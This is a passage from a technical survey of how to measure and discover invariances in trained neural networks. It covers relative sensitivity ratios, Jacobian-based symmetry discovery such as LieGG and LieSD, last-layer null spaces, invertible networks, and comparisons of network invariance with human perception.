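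### Why the raw number misleads

A network that gives the same output for every image has a local equivariance error of zero for every transformation. Comparing models of equal accuracy excludes this case, but the models' logits can still differ in scale. Dividing all of a classifier's logits by 10 doesn't change the predicted class, but it divides the squared sensitivity of the logits by 100.

As a small example, networks A and B each have two inputs and one output, and the tangent vector of rotation at some input is (1, 0). A computes 0.1x1 + 0.1x2, and B computes 0.2x1 + 2x2. Each network's average squared sensitivity over all directions is half the sum of its squared coefficients.

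| Network | Squared sensitivity to rotation | Average over all directions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| B | 0.04 | 2.02 | 0.02 |

A's raw sensitivity to rotation is a quarter of B's. But A responds to rotation as much as to any other input change, while B's squared response to rotation is a fiftieth of its average across input changes, so only B is selectively insensitive to rotation.

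### Sensitivity to deformations relative to noise

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, use a ratio of this kind. They study diffeomorphisms, smooth deformations that move each point of an image slightly without tearing or folding it. They generate random deformations τ that displace points near the centre by about one pixel, and random noise η that changes the pixel values by the same total amount on average. The relative sensitivity is

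R = ⟨‖f(τx) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for a typical value, usually the median, over test images and random draws. Multiplying the output by a constant leaves R unchanged, and for a constant network R is 0/0, which is undefined rather than perfect. Random directions are mostly null, as the count of outputs against pixels showed, so a network with R far below 1 responds even less to deformations than to changes it already largely ignores.

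Before training, R was close to 1 in every architecture tested, including modern convolutional ones, so the architecture alone does not provide this invariance. After training, R was usually between 0.01 and 0.1 on four image datasets for ResNets and EfficientNets, which are modern convolutional networks. The networks needed about 1,000 training images before R began to fall, and training without shifted or flipped copies of the images made little difference. In a fully connected network, R rose during training. In LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1989, it fell only to about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other datasets.

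*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) gives a plausible explanation for the failure of fully connected networks. Shallow fully connected networks can learn to ignore a fixed direction in the input space, but they can be poor at learning invariance to rotation or smooth deformation, where the direction to ignore is different for each image.

Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, Petrini and colleagues found that the test error was roughly 0.2√R. This formula gives an error of 2 percent for R = 0.01 and 20 percent for R = 1. The correlation between the logarithms of R and the test error was 0.97. They also tried dividing the response to deformations by the typical squared difference between the outputs for two different test images. This also corrects for scale, but on CIFAR-10 it predicted the error much less well. On other datasets the choice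 mattered less:

| Dataset | Correlation with test error, divided by differences between images | Correlation with test error, divided by response to noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs) | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.87 | 0.81 |

R can be low because its denominator, sensitivity to noise, is large. When Petrini and colleagues trained on more images, sensitivity to deformations rose in some cases and fell in others, but sensitivity to noise always rose and R always fell. They think sensitivity to noise rises because an accurate classifier must change its output steeply at the boundary between classes. Suppose the label depends on one coordinate, and two training points with opposite labels are close in that coordinate but far apart in the others. A function that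 ignores the other coordinates has to change steeply to fit both points, but one that uses them can change gradually.

This seems to conflict with the survey by Novak and colleagues, in which networks with smaller Jacobians generalised better. But they measured the Jacobians of the output probabilities in fully connected networks, without dividing by how much the outputs vary between images. Petrini and colleagues did divide by this variation, and compared different architectures and amounts of data. A network that generalises better can therefore have higher or lower total sensitivity, depending on what differs between the networks and how one scales the output.

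### Infinitesimal and finite tests

Petrini and colleagues would have preferred infinitesimal deformations, but found that R then depended on how they interpolated brightness between pixels. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have the values 0, 0 and 1. With straight-line interpolation, the middle pixel changes at a rate of 1 if the picture slides one way and 0 if it slides the other. Using half the difference between its two neighbours gives a rate of 0.5 in both directions. The tangent vector therefore depends partly on which interpolation method the researcher chooses. Once the displacement reached about a pixel, the method no longer affected R.

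An earlier finite test, from *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, 2009), measures the invariance of individual hidden units. It sets each unit's threshold so that the unit fires on about 1 percent of random inputs, then transforms the inputs that activate the unit most and counts how often it still fires. The score is this local firing rate divided by the rate on random inputs. A unit that always fires scores 1, while a unit that fires on 1 percent of random inputs but on every transformed version of the inputs that activate it most scores 100. The division serves the same purpose as the one in R.

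Besides computer-generated stripes, Goodfellow and colleagues used natural video, treating the frames just before and after an image as its transformed versions. This let them test invariance to an object's rotation in depth, which they could not easily simulate. In a convolutional network, the score for this rotation rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second, while deeper layers of stacked autoencoders brought only modest gains. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) say they believe this was the first study of invariances in deep networks, and note that its method can only test transformations known in advance.

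A finite test can miss an error if it uses the wrong steps. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) show this in *Alias-Free ViT* for XCiT-Nano, a small vision transformer. They compared the original model with a version that adapts its sampling grid to the image and with their own, which filters out aliasing. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images that each version classified correctly, and the percentage whose predicted class stayed the same after a random shift that wrapped around the edges.

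| Version | Accuracy | Unchanged after whole-pixel shift | Unchanged after half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 83.7 | 82.0 |
| Adaptive grid | 68.4 | 100.0 | 87.5 |
| Alias-free | 70.5 | 99.2 | 98.7 |

The adaptive version would have appeared perfectly invariant if it had been tested only with whole-pixel shifts. The type of shift can also change the ranking of models. When Michaeli and Soudry moved the cropping window, so that some content left the picture, a plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy. Under sub-pixel shifts, it did better than the unmodified XCiT and two other transformers with convolutional or hierarchical designs.

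The choice of angles also matters when measuring rotation. *EquiVLA* (2026) tests the robot-control model GR00T N1.5 at eight angles, 45 degrees apart. Rebuilding the model's components to be equivariant to rotation cut the average error from 7.754 to 0.284. When only the component that produces the robot's actions was equivariant, the error was higher at the angles halfway between quarter turns, so testing only quarter turns would have understated it. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) avoids choosing angles by defining the error as an average over all rotations.

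An error is easier to interpret as a share of something that matters for the task. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) expresses it as a percentage of the training loss. Suppose the correct value is 9 and a network predicts 9 for one orientation of an object and 11 for another. The squared errors are 0 and 4, averaging 2. Predicting their mean, 10, both times would give a squared error of 1, so half of the loss comes from the inconsistency between orientations. The paper criticises an earlier measure for mixing this inconsistency with the difficulty of the task. After correction for difficulty, rotation errors appeared worst at a different stage of a generative model's process.

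The problem of the constant network recurs in tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed such models pairs of characters and asked whether the second was a rotation of the first. Qwen3-VL-8B answered no to every pair of handwritten English letters, including all the rotated pairs, and was still right half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 99.6 percent of the pairs of different letters and recognised 37 percent of the rotated pairs.

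Qiu and colleagues also tested four image encoders by measuring how similar each encoder's features were for an image and its rotated copy. Similarity was high up to about 30 degrees and then fell, most steeply for DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer. These values also need a baseline, because an encoder that gives similar features to all black characters on a white background will score well even if it isn't specifically invariant to rotation.

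A test can also measure invariance in the part of the system that reads the features, rather than in the features themselves. *What DINO saw* (2026) transforms an image, computes DINOv2's features, undoes the transformation on the features, and passes them to a linear classifier that labels each region of the image. The score for overlap with the correct regions was 0.762 without a transformation, 0.760 after a shift that wrapped around the edges, and 0.456 after a quarter turn. DINOv2's features depend on position, and the paper infers from the shift result that the classifier had learned to largely ignore that dependence.

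## Can the Jacobian reveal an invariance nobody suspected?

The test JGx = 0 needs a generator G chosen in advance. *LieGG* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2022) solves for G instead. The name is short for Lie group generators, and a Lie group is a continuous family of transformations, such as rotations. The method trains a network, computes its gradients on the training data, and finds the matrices G that satisfy the condition at every data point. Each solution generates a transformation that the network ignores, even if nobody had thought to test for it.

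### One equation per data point

For a network with n inputs and one output, the condition on an unknown n × n matrix h at a data point x is

∇f(x)ᵀ h x = Σ (∂f/∂xi) hij xj = 0,

where the sum runs over all i and j. The gradient and x are known numbers, so this is one linear equation in the n² entries of h. Moskalev and colleagues stack these equations, one row per data point, into what they call the network polarisation matrix. They then take its singular value decomposition. The singular vectors with singular values near zero, each folded back into an n × n matrix, are the generators of the learned symmetries.

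We again use f = x1² + x2², with the data points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The gradient is (2x1, 2x2), so with the unknowns in the order h11, h12, h21, h22, each point gives the row (2x1², 2x1x2, 2x1x2, 2x2²).

| Data point | Row of the matrix | Condition on h |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | h11 = 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 2) | h22 = 0 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 2, 2, 2) | h11 + h12 + h21 + h22 = 0 |

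Together the conditions leave only h12 = −h21, so the null vector is any multiple of (0, 1, −1, 0). Written as a 2×2 matrix, (0, 1, −1, 0) has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and generates clockwise rotation. The singular values are about 4.27, 2, 1.32 and 0. More data could not remove this solution, because the two middle entries of a row are equal at every point.

Unlike the average gradient outer product, LieGG can find this symmetry, because a single matrix h gives a different direction hx at each x. But LieGG must solve for the n² entries of h instead of the n entries of a single direction.

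### Symmetry variance and symmetry bias

The singular values of a trained network are rarely exactly zero, so Moskalev and colleagues define two measures of how well it has learned a symmetry. The symmetry variance is the square of the smallest singular value, divided by the number of data points. If the squared entries of h add up to 1, this equals the network's average squared sensitivity to the transformation it ignores most. For a single output, it is the local equivariance error of Gruver and colleagues, except that LieGG finds the transformation instead of starting with a given one.

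The symmetry bias is the distance, in the Frobenius norm, between a singular vector reshaped into a matrix and the nearest generator of the true symmetry, so computing it requires knowing that symmetry. Suppose a network's least sensitive direction is proportional to (0.1, 1, −1, 0.1), which rotates a picture while slightly enlarging it. Scaled to unit length, this direction has a bias of about 0.1 relative to rotation. Pure enlargement has a bias of 1, and a random 2 × 2 matrix typically has a bias of about 0.87, because rotation occupies only one of the four dimensions.

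Every matrix has a smallest singular value, so LieGG always produces a best candidate, even for a network that has learned no symmetry. Like other raw sensitivities, the symmetry variance needs a baseline, such as the other singular values, and depends on the scale of the outputs. To remove that dependence on scale, Moskalev and colleagues rescaled each digit classifier's logit vector to unit length.

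### What LieGG found in trained networks

Their first test used a function of two five-dimensional vectors, a and b:

sin‖a‖ − ½‖b‖³ + a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖).

The function depends only on the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them, so rotating or reflecting both together leaves it unchanged. These rotations and reflections form the group O(5). Rotation in five dimensions has ten independent generators, one for each pair of axes. After Moskalev and colleagues trained an ordinary fully connected network on the function, the ten smallest singular values were near zero and their singular vectors matched the rotation generators. Small training sets were enough to recover the generators, and larger ones lowered the symmetry variance. As a control, they applied LieGG to an untrained network with O(5) symmetry built in, and both measures were zero.

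The published code searches only for a single 5 × 5 matrix that acts on both vectors, so it assumes that the two vectors transform in the same way. Such a matrix has 25 entries, whereas an arbitrary linear transformation of the ten inputs has 100.

Images require a much stronger assumption. For a digit of 784 pixels, h would have 614,656 entries. The standard MNIST training set has 60,000 images, so one equation per image would leave at least 554,656 dimensions of solutions, whatever the network had learned. Even ten equations per image, one for each logit, would leave at least 14,656. Moskalev and colleagues therefore let h be a 2 × 2 matrix that moves positions in the image plane. Its four numbers cover rotation, enlargement, two kinds of stretching, and combinations of these, such as shears. They also blur the images before training, because brightness jumps from one pixel to the next.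 Restricting h to these transformations means LieGG cannot discover that a network ignores shifts or changes in stroke thickness or brightness.

On randomly rotated MNIST digits, Moskalev and colleagues compared a two-layer network of 40,000 weights with a six-layer network of 160,000. Both networks were least sensitive to a transformation close to rotation, but in the smaller network this transformation also included some enlargement and shear. The singular values were further from zero than in the regression test, so both networks were only partly invariant.

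Two features of this test weaken the result. The published code differentiates the sum of the ten outputs, so a rotation that raised one class's score and lowered another's by the same amount would count as no change. Computing a separate row for each output would fix this. The images may also bias the test towards finding rotation invariance. A round 0 looks almost the same after a small turn, so its rows contain small numbers for rotation even if the network responds strongly to every change in the pixels. An untrained network would provide a baseline for this effect.

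Moskalev and colleagues then varied the networks from 40,000 to 200,000 weights and from one to five hidden layers. Networks with more weights tended to have lower symmetry variance and bias. At the same number of weights, deeper networks had lower variance, but the bias fluctuated beyond three hidden layers. Across all networks, test accuracy correlated with symmetry variance at −0.49 and with symmetry bias at −0.31. More accurate networks tended to be more invariant, but the squared correlations are only 0.24 and 0.10, and some equally accurate networks had learned the symmetry to different degrees. Network size may explain part of this relationship if it improved both accuracy and invariance.

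They also measured the symmetry after each layer of a seven-layer network. Training the first three layers separately before training the whole network made the intermediate layers more invariant to rotation than training all the layers at once. The training method made little difference in the last two layers.

### False symmetries

Too few data points produce false solutions. With only (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the worked example, h12 and h21 could take any values. The matrix whose only non-zero entry is h12 = 1 would pass, although it generates a shear, which changes f at most points. Otto and colleagues prove that a finite number of random samples almost surely removes every false solution. Their proof does not give the number, but they derive a sufficient one for polynomials. In the worked example, the rate of change of f is always a combination of x1², x1x2 and x2², so almost any three points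 are enough. In experiments, Moskalev and colleagues needed 0.25 percent of the training samples to recover the symmetry in the regression test and about 5 percent for the digits.

Adding data does not help if the data fill only part of the input space. In the worked example, if x1 = x2 at every training point, every row is a multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1), so three of the four singular values are zero however many points there are.

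*Symmetry Discovery for Different Data Types* (Hu, Li and Lin, 2024) extends the approach to equivariance with a method called LieSD, which solves for an input generator and an output generator together. In one task, a network predicts the motion of two bodies under gravity. The bodies have equal masses and the origin is at their centre of mass, so one body's position is always minus the other's. A generator that acts only on the sum of the two positions, which is always zero, satisfies every equation but reflects only how the researchers set up the data. Hu and colleagues exclude such solutions by requiring each position and momentum to transform separately. LieSD then finds one singular value near zero, and the corresponding singular vector is the rotation generator.

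The generators LieSD finds also depend on how the output is represented. In another task, a network predicts a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix that describes how a body's mass is distributed. When Hu and colleagues treated the matrix as a list of nine numbers, LieSD found 26 near-null generators, none of them meaningful. Three of the nine numbers repeat others, so a generator that acts only on the differences between repeated numbers, which are always zero, has no effect. When the researchers required the output to transform as a matrix, LieSD found five generators: three for rotation, one for scaling, and one that changes nothing.

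With a suitable family of candidate transformations, the number of near-zero singular values can match the number of symmetries. LieSD analyzed a classifier that identifies top quarks from the energies and momenta of 20 particles in a collision. Seven of the 16 singular values were near zero, and they corresponded to the task's seven symmetries: three rotations, three changes in the observer's velocity, and scaling. LieSD did not need the number of symmetries in advance. A rival method, LieGAN, which learns transformations that preserve the distribution of the data, does need it, and did worse when Hu and colleagues set it to nine. On the two-body task, LieGAN was more accurate when the data were spread evenly but failed when they were not, while LieSD still worked.

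A further check needs no new data. If matrices A and B both generate symmetries, so does their Lie bracket, AB − BA. In the worked example with only two points, let A have h12 = 1 and B have h21 = 1, with zeros elsewhere. Both satisfy the constraints from those points, but AB − BA has 1 and −1 on its diagonal, which violates h11 = 0, so A and B can't both generate symmetries. *Data-driven discovery of intrinsic Lie point symmetries of differential equation systems* (2026) uses brackets to check its results after recovering them, whereas some other recent methods impose the bracket condition during the search. The check can't catch a false generator that appears alone, because the bracket of a matrix with itself is zero.

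Even a correct solution describes only the network, which may lack a symmetry that the data have. *LieAugmenter* (2025) criticises methods that probe trained networks because they assume that a network must learn the symmetry to perform well. A large network trained on few examples may fit them without learning the symmetry.

### Nonlinear and local symmetries

LieGG covers only linear transformations in connected families, so it misses mirror reflections. For example, it cannot find that swapping x1 and x2 leaves x1² + x2² unchanged. In the O(5) test, it recovered the rotations but could not check the reflections.

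Otto and colleagues allow nonlinear transformations as well as linear ones. They replace hx with the velocity of the point x under a smooth family of transformations. This velocity can be any smooth function of x. The condition is still linear in the unknown generator, so its solutions still form a null space. They prove that this null space determines every symmetry reachable by small steps within a group of candidate transformations chosen by the researcher. LieGG is the special case in which the transformations are linear and the output stays the same.

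For example, no linear transformation generated by a non-zero h leaves f = x1³ + x2 unchanged. Moving points with velocity (1, −3x1²) does leave f unchanged, since 3x1² × 1 + 1 × (−3x1²) = 0. Among velocities with polynomial entries of degree two or less, this is the only solution up to scale. If we allow degree three, multiplying this velocity by x1 or x2 gives two more independent solutions. All three move points along the same level curves at different speeds, so the number of symmetries found depends on the candidates as well as on the function.

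In *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery*, Karjol, Laxmi and AP (2026) drop the fixed generator and instead look for the null space of the Jacobian at each point. A single output rules out only one dimension, so narrowing the symmetry directions further requires several outputs. In their hardest test of this kind, functions with six inputs and four outputs leave two null dimensions at each point. If the number of null dimensions is the same at every point, the null spaces are tangent to surfaces on which all the outputs are constant.

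Experiments by Karjol and colleagues, which use sampled functions instead of trained networks, also show why symmetries are hard to count. With 1,024 noisy samples, the existing method Beyond-Affine located the space of generators to within about half a degree when it was given the correct dimension. Otherwise, most of its error came from choosing the wrong dimension. Karjol and colleagues also took a function with all ten rotation symmetries of five-dimensional space and added a term of strength ε that breaks some of them. The exact number of symmetries drops from ten to four for any non-zero ε, while the first non-zero eigenvalue grows in proportion to ε². The eigenvalues therefore describe an approximate symmetry better than the count does.

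In *Explicit Discovery of Nonlinear Symmetries from Dynamic Data*, Hu, Li and Lin (2025) search for nonlinear symmetries in networks that predict how physical systems change over time. Their method, LieNLSD, writes the unknown velocity as a weighted sum of functions from a library, such as 1, x and x², and uses the trained network's Jacobian to solve for the weights. They note that linear methods miss even simple shifts for the wave equation. Training neural equation solvers on extra data generated from the recovered symmetries improved their long-range accuracy by more than 20 percent.

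A fixed library contains only functions that someone thought to include. In *LieDiscover*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to build the library, rewarding new expressions that increase the number of symmetries found. On eight differential equations, their method recovered generators that include exponential and trigonometric terms. They warn that related functions in a library can also produce false solutions. For example, if a library contains 1, sin²x and cos²x, the weights 1, −1 and −1 give a velocity of zero, which passes every test. LieDiscover fits an explicit equation to the data and differentiates that equation, so its results concern the data, not what a network has learned.

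The benchmarks in these papers have known symmetries, so researchers can check the answers. The results show that the methods can recover a symmetry without being given it, but they don't yet show that the methods can find one new to science.

### From gradients to formulas

When a network has one output, its gradients also describe the quantity it responds to. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, recovers that quantity as a formula. Suppose a classifier computes a simple quantity g(x), distorts it with an increasing function φ that has no simple formula, and converts the result into a probability. By the chain rule,

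∇φ(g(x)) = φ′(g(x)) ∇g(x),

so the distortion changes the gradient's length but not its direction. For instance, exp(x1² + x2²) has an enormous gradient at (3, 4), but it points along (0.6, 0.8), the same direction as the gradient of x1² + x2². The two functions have the same level sets.

Wetzel removes the network's final step, which produces the probability, and discards inputs that the network classifies with near certainty. He scales the gradients at the remaining inputs to unit length. He then uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines formulas, to search for a formula whose gradients match these when scaled the same way.

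In six tests with two to six input variables, this procedure recovered the exact form of the classification rule four times and an approximation twice. Fitting a formula directly to the labels recovered three of the six rules. In one of the approximations, the procedure returned x1x2 − D when the rule was x1x2/D > 1, where D = (x3 − x4)² + (x5 − x6)². Wetzel suggests that the search had approximated the division, but the network may itself have learned x1x2 − D. Both formulas put the boundary at x1x2 = D, and the labels specify only which side of the boundary an input is on, not the shape of the network's other level sets.

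A seventh test shows that a formula can predict the labels without describing the network. In one class, x1x2 and x3x4 were both above 1, and in the other, both were below 1. Fitting a formula directly to the labels gave x1x2, which ignores x3 and x4. Using the network's gradients instead gave x1x2 + x3x4, so the network responds to x3 and x4 as well.

*Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (Patel and Wetzel, 2024) applies the method to hidden units. The networks are trained to give similar internal values to two observations of the same moving particle and different values to observations of different particles. A quantity that stays constant along each path, such as energy, solves this task. For a mass on a spring with position x and velocity v, the method recovered v² + x², which is twice the energy. This is the function from the worked example,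 and as time passes, (x, v) rotates around one of its circular level sets.

Patel and Wetzel also trained networks to match a matrix A with MAM⁻¹, which describes the same linear transformation in different coordinates. This change preserves both the determinant and the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). The networks tended to learn the trace, and Patel and Wetzel obtained the determinant only by training on matrices that all had the same trace. A network whose output depends only on the trace has the intended invariance, but it also ignores all other changes that preserve the trace, including those that alter the determinant.

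## Are the changes a network ignores the ones people would ignore?

The networks that learned a matrix's trace had the invariance their designers wanted, but they also ignored changes to the determinant. Image classifiers can be too invariant in the same way. Nobody has a formula for what they ignore, so researchers turn the ignored directions into pictures or words and compare these with human judgement.

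People can ignore a change by failing to see it, or by seeing it and still giving the object the same name. An object classifier should ignore many changes that people see, such as a new background. The same network can therefore match people on a test of naming objects but not on a test of seeing changes.

### The null space of the last layer

*Make it SING* (Yadid, Levi and colleagues, 2026), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, describes ignored directions in words. Its method studies the null space of a classifier's last layer, not that of the whole network's Jacobian. The earlier layers compute a list of features f, and the last layer multiplies f by a weight matrix W to produce the logits. The singular value decomposition of W splits f into a part that affects the logits and a null part that does not. For example, if the only logit is f1 + f2 and the features are (3, 1),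 the null part is (1, −1). Removing it leaves (2, 2), and the logit is still 4.

By the chain rule, the whole network also ignores any changes that the earlier layers discard, and SING cannot detect these. But the last layer is linear, so its null space is the same for every image, and removing even a large null-space component of its input leaves the logits unchanged.

To interpret the null part, Yadid and colleagues use CLIP, a model that maps images and captions to vectors in one space, where the vectors for an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions. For each classifier, they fit a linear map from its features to CLIP's image vectors, using 10,000 images. On a validation set, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with CLIP's vectors, and nonlinear maps reached only 0.90.

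They then translate the features with and without the null part and compute two scores. The image score is the angle between the two translations and measures how much the content changed overall. The attribute score is the change in the angle to a caption such as "an image of a jellyfish". If removing the null part reduces the angle between a picture and its caption from 70 degrees to 66, the attribute score is 4. A good classifier should have a high image score and an attribute score near zero for the correct class, because its null space would hold a lot of content but little that identifies the object. *SING* (2026), an online demonstration of the method, counts a score as substantial if the image score is above 12 degrees or the attribute score is above 4 in either direction.

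Yadid and colleagues compared five ImageNet classifiers by the ratio of the image score to the attribute score. DinoViT, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, had the highest ratio, and ResNeXt101, a convolutional network pretrained on loosely labelled photographs, had the lowest. The order stayed the same when EVA02, another image-text model, replaced CLIP. In ResNet50, some classes, such as porcupines and sports cars, lost much more of their identity with the null part than others did.

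A low attribute score isn't always desirable. Of 30 concepts tested on DinoViT's features for Arabian camels, "desert" was the closest, and removing the null part of the features hardly changed their angles to the concepts. The information about the desert is therefore mostly in the part that affects the logits, so the classifier may be using the background as evidence of a camel.

In another test, the researchers moved the features of sports cars towards the caption "an image of a jellyfish" until the image score reached 40 degrees. They used only null directions, so the logits stayed the same. The table gives the resulting attribute scores, where lower is better, along with each network's number of features and minimum number of null dimensions (the number of features minus the 1,000 logits). The feature counts come from the standard designs, except DinoViT's, which comes from the paper's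 code. The paper gives EfficientNet's size as B4 in the text but B0 in its list of models.

| Network | Features | Minimum null dimensions | Attribute score (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 1,792 (B4) or 1,280 (B0) | 792 or 280 | 12.38 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 1,048 | 12.04 |
| ResNeXt101 | 2,048 | 1,048 | 11.15 |
| BiT-ResNet | 2,048 | 1,048 | 9.19 |
| DinoViT | 1,024 | 24 | 5.0 |

DinoViT's null space may be very small. Randomly placed null directions would contain on average 2.3 percent of the squared length of DinoViT's features and 51 percent of ResNet50's. Yadid and colleagues do not correct their ranking for this. Taking the ratio of the two scores helps, since halving a small shift roughly halves both. But a shift in a random direction would also have a high ratio, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions it would be nearly perpendicular to the caption's direction.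 A high ratio can therefore mean that the null space contains harmless content, such as backgrounds, or little except noise.

The jellyfish test also favours small null spaces, since 24 directions offer fewer ways to approach a caption than 1,048 do. Repeating both tests on each network with as many random directions as it has null dimensions would give a baseline. But the number of features can't explain all the differences. The three networks with 2,048 features range from 9.19 to 12.04, and EfficientNet scored worst even though its null space is smaller than theirs.

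### Different pictures with the same logits

SING alters a list of features, and there may be no image that produces the altered list. Yadid and colleagues use an image generator to make pictures from the translated features, but only as illustrations. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem with an invertible network, which has as many outputs as inputs and can run backwards. The classifier uses some of the outputs as logits and disregards the rest. The full map from image to outputs has no null directions, so the disregarded outputs contain everything the classifier ignores.

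The researchers combined the logits of one image with the disregarded outputs of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture had exactly the logits of the first image but looked like the second. This worked for almost any pair of images, with all 1,000 ImageNet logits matched. The network was competitive for its time, with an ImageNet error of 29.5 percent, compared with 30.4 for ResNet18 and 24.7 for ResNet50. The researchers also found approximate matches for ResNet152, an ordinary network, by adjusting the pixels of one image until its logits were close to those of another.

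A network can ignore the object itself because training rewards correct labels, whichever clues the network uses. Suppose x1 is the brightness of a marker pixel, x2 describes the shape of a digit, and the two always agree in training. The functions x1 and (x1 + x2)/2 then fit the training data equally well. The Jacobian of the first is (1, 0), so changing only x2 moves the input in a null direction, even though the digit's true class changes.

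Jacobsen and colleagues created this situation in MNIST by adding a pixel whose position indicated the class. An ordinary residual network made no errors on the training digits, but when the researchers removed the pixel from the test digits, it misclassified 73.8 percent of them. When they instead used a background texture that indicated the class in training but was random in testing, the error was 87.8 percent.

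They attribute the failure to the usual training loss, which increases the information about the class in the logits. Once the logits predict the labels, the loss doesn't reward adding further clues, which can remain in the disregarded outputs. To fix this, they trained a second classifier to predict the class from those outputs while training the network to make that impossible. In the invertible network, this cut the error without the pixel from 57.1 to 34.7 percent, and the error with random textures from 73.7 to 60.0 percent. After this training on ordinary MNIST digits, swapping the disregarded outputs changed a digit's style but not its identity.

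### From a goose to a dog at constant confidence

Invertible networks are rare, but level set traversal, a method from Balasubramanian and colleagues, can follow the level sets of any differentiable classifier. It starts from a source image and moves towards a target image of another class. At each step, it takes the difference between the target and the current image, subtracts the component along the gradient of the loss for the source class, and moves the image by a fraction of what remains. It then makes the small correction that restores lost confidence and repeats, stopping if confidence falls too far below its value for the source image.

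In one example, a ResNet-50 classified every image on the path from a goose to a Scottish terrier as a goose with very high confidence, although the last image was plainly a dog. The researchers started from about 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ran the method toward five target images for each. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the typical difference between the final image and the target was 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image.

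The final image is a photograph of a dog with a faint change that makes the network classify it as a goose, so it could equally serve as an example of oversensitivity. Jacobsen and colleagues make the general point that the same error counts as too much invariance if we compare the image with the goose, and too much sensitivity if we compare it with the dog.

The path is better evidence of invariance than its endpoint. Even along the straight line from the source to the final image, average confidence in the source class was 0.96. Ordinary attacks, which add a faint change to an image to make the network predict a chosen class, do not produce such paths. Confidence in the chosen class falls to nearly zero on the straight line between the attacked image and a genuine image of that class.

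Balasubramanian and colleagues measured the invariance over a wider region by averaging a network's confidence over triangles whose corners were the source image and two of the final images. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn to classify images correctly after small changes designed to fool the network.

| Network | Confidence at the source | Average over the triangles | Difference between final image and target |
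|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.008 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.029 |
| DeiT-S (a vision transformer) | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.011 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.046 |

The triangles suggest that adversarial training made ResNet-50 more invariant, while the distances to the targets suggest the opposite. A linear score w · x shows why the distances can mislead. The distance from the target to the nearest point with the source's score is the difference between the two scores divided by the length of w. If the scores differ by 10, that distance is 0.1 when w has length 100 and 1 when w has length 10. A level set can therefore pass very close to an image of a dog because the network is highly sensitive there, not because it is invariant. The triangles avoid this problem, but their results differ between architectures. Relative to the confidence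 at the source, average confidence across the triangles rose from 57 to 94 percent for ResNet-50 but hardly changed for DeiT-S.

### Which changes people can see

*Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) used the Jacobian to predict which changes people can see. The prediction assumes that a layer's responses carry random noise of a fixed size, and that an observer can detect a distortion when it changes the responses enough relative to that noise. The predicted detection threshold is therefore inversely proportional to the network's sensitivity in the distortion's direction. The most and least noticeable distortions should be the Jacobian's singular vectors with the largest and smallest singular values. If these values are 10 and 0.1, the least noticeable distortion should have to be 100 times as large as the most noticeable one for people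 to see it.

The researchers computed both distortions at six layers of VGG16, a convolutional network trained to recognise objects, for each of six photographs. On each trial, an observer saw the original photograph and a distorted version for one second each and chose the one that looked more distorted. The threshold was the strength at which the observer chose correctly 75 percent of the time, and the researchers estimated it from 120 trials per distortion.

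In a test with ten observers, early layers predicted human sensitivity better than deep ones. The distortions predicted to be most noticeable became easier to see with depth, but so, in general, did those predicted to be least noticeable. Deep layers therefore barely responded to changes that people could see. Berardino and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned too much invariance, or that the architecture may be responsible, since the deepest layer tested had fewer outputs than the image had pixels. Testing an untrained VGG16 would help separate these explanations. Naming objects may require ignoring visible changes, so the result doesn't show that deep layers are bad at it.

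A further experiment trained models on human ratings of distorted images, which removed the mismatch between the two tasks. A four-layer convolutional network with 436,908 parameters and a 12-parameter model of early visual processing predicted new ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.82. But when 19 observers viewed each model's extreme distortions, the small model predicted their detection thresholds much better. The convolutional network did slightly worse than the early layers of VGG16, even though VGG16 had not been trained on the ratings. Ordinary test images had not revealed this difference because they rarely vary in the directions that a particular model ignores.

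Testing two distortions for each model requires many tests when there are many models. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, instead look for one pair of distortions that separates a set of models. For each model, they take the logarithm of the ratio of its sensitivities to the two distortions, and choose the pair for which this number varies most between models. If one model is four times as sensitive to the first distortion and another is four times as sensitive to the second, measuring human thresholds for the two distortions would show which model is closer to human vision.

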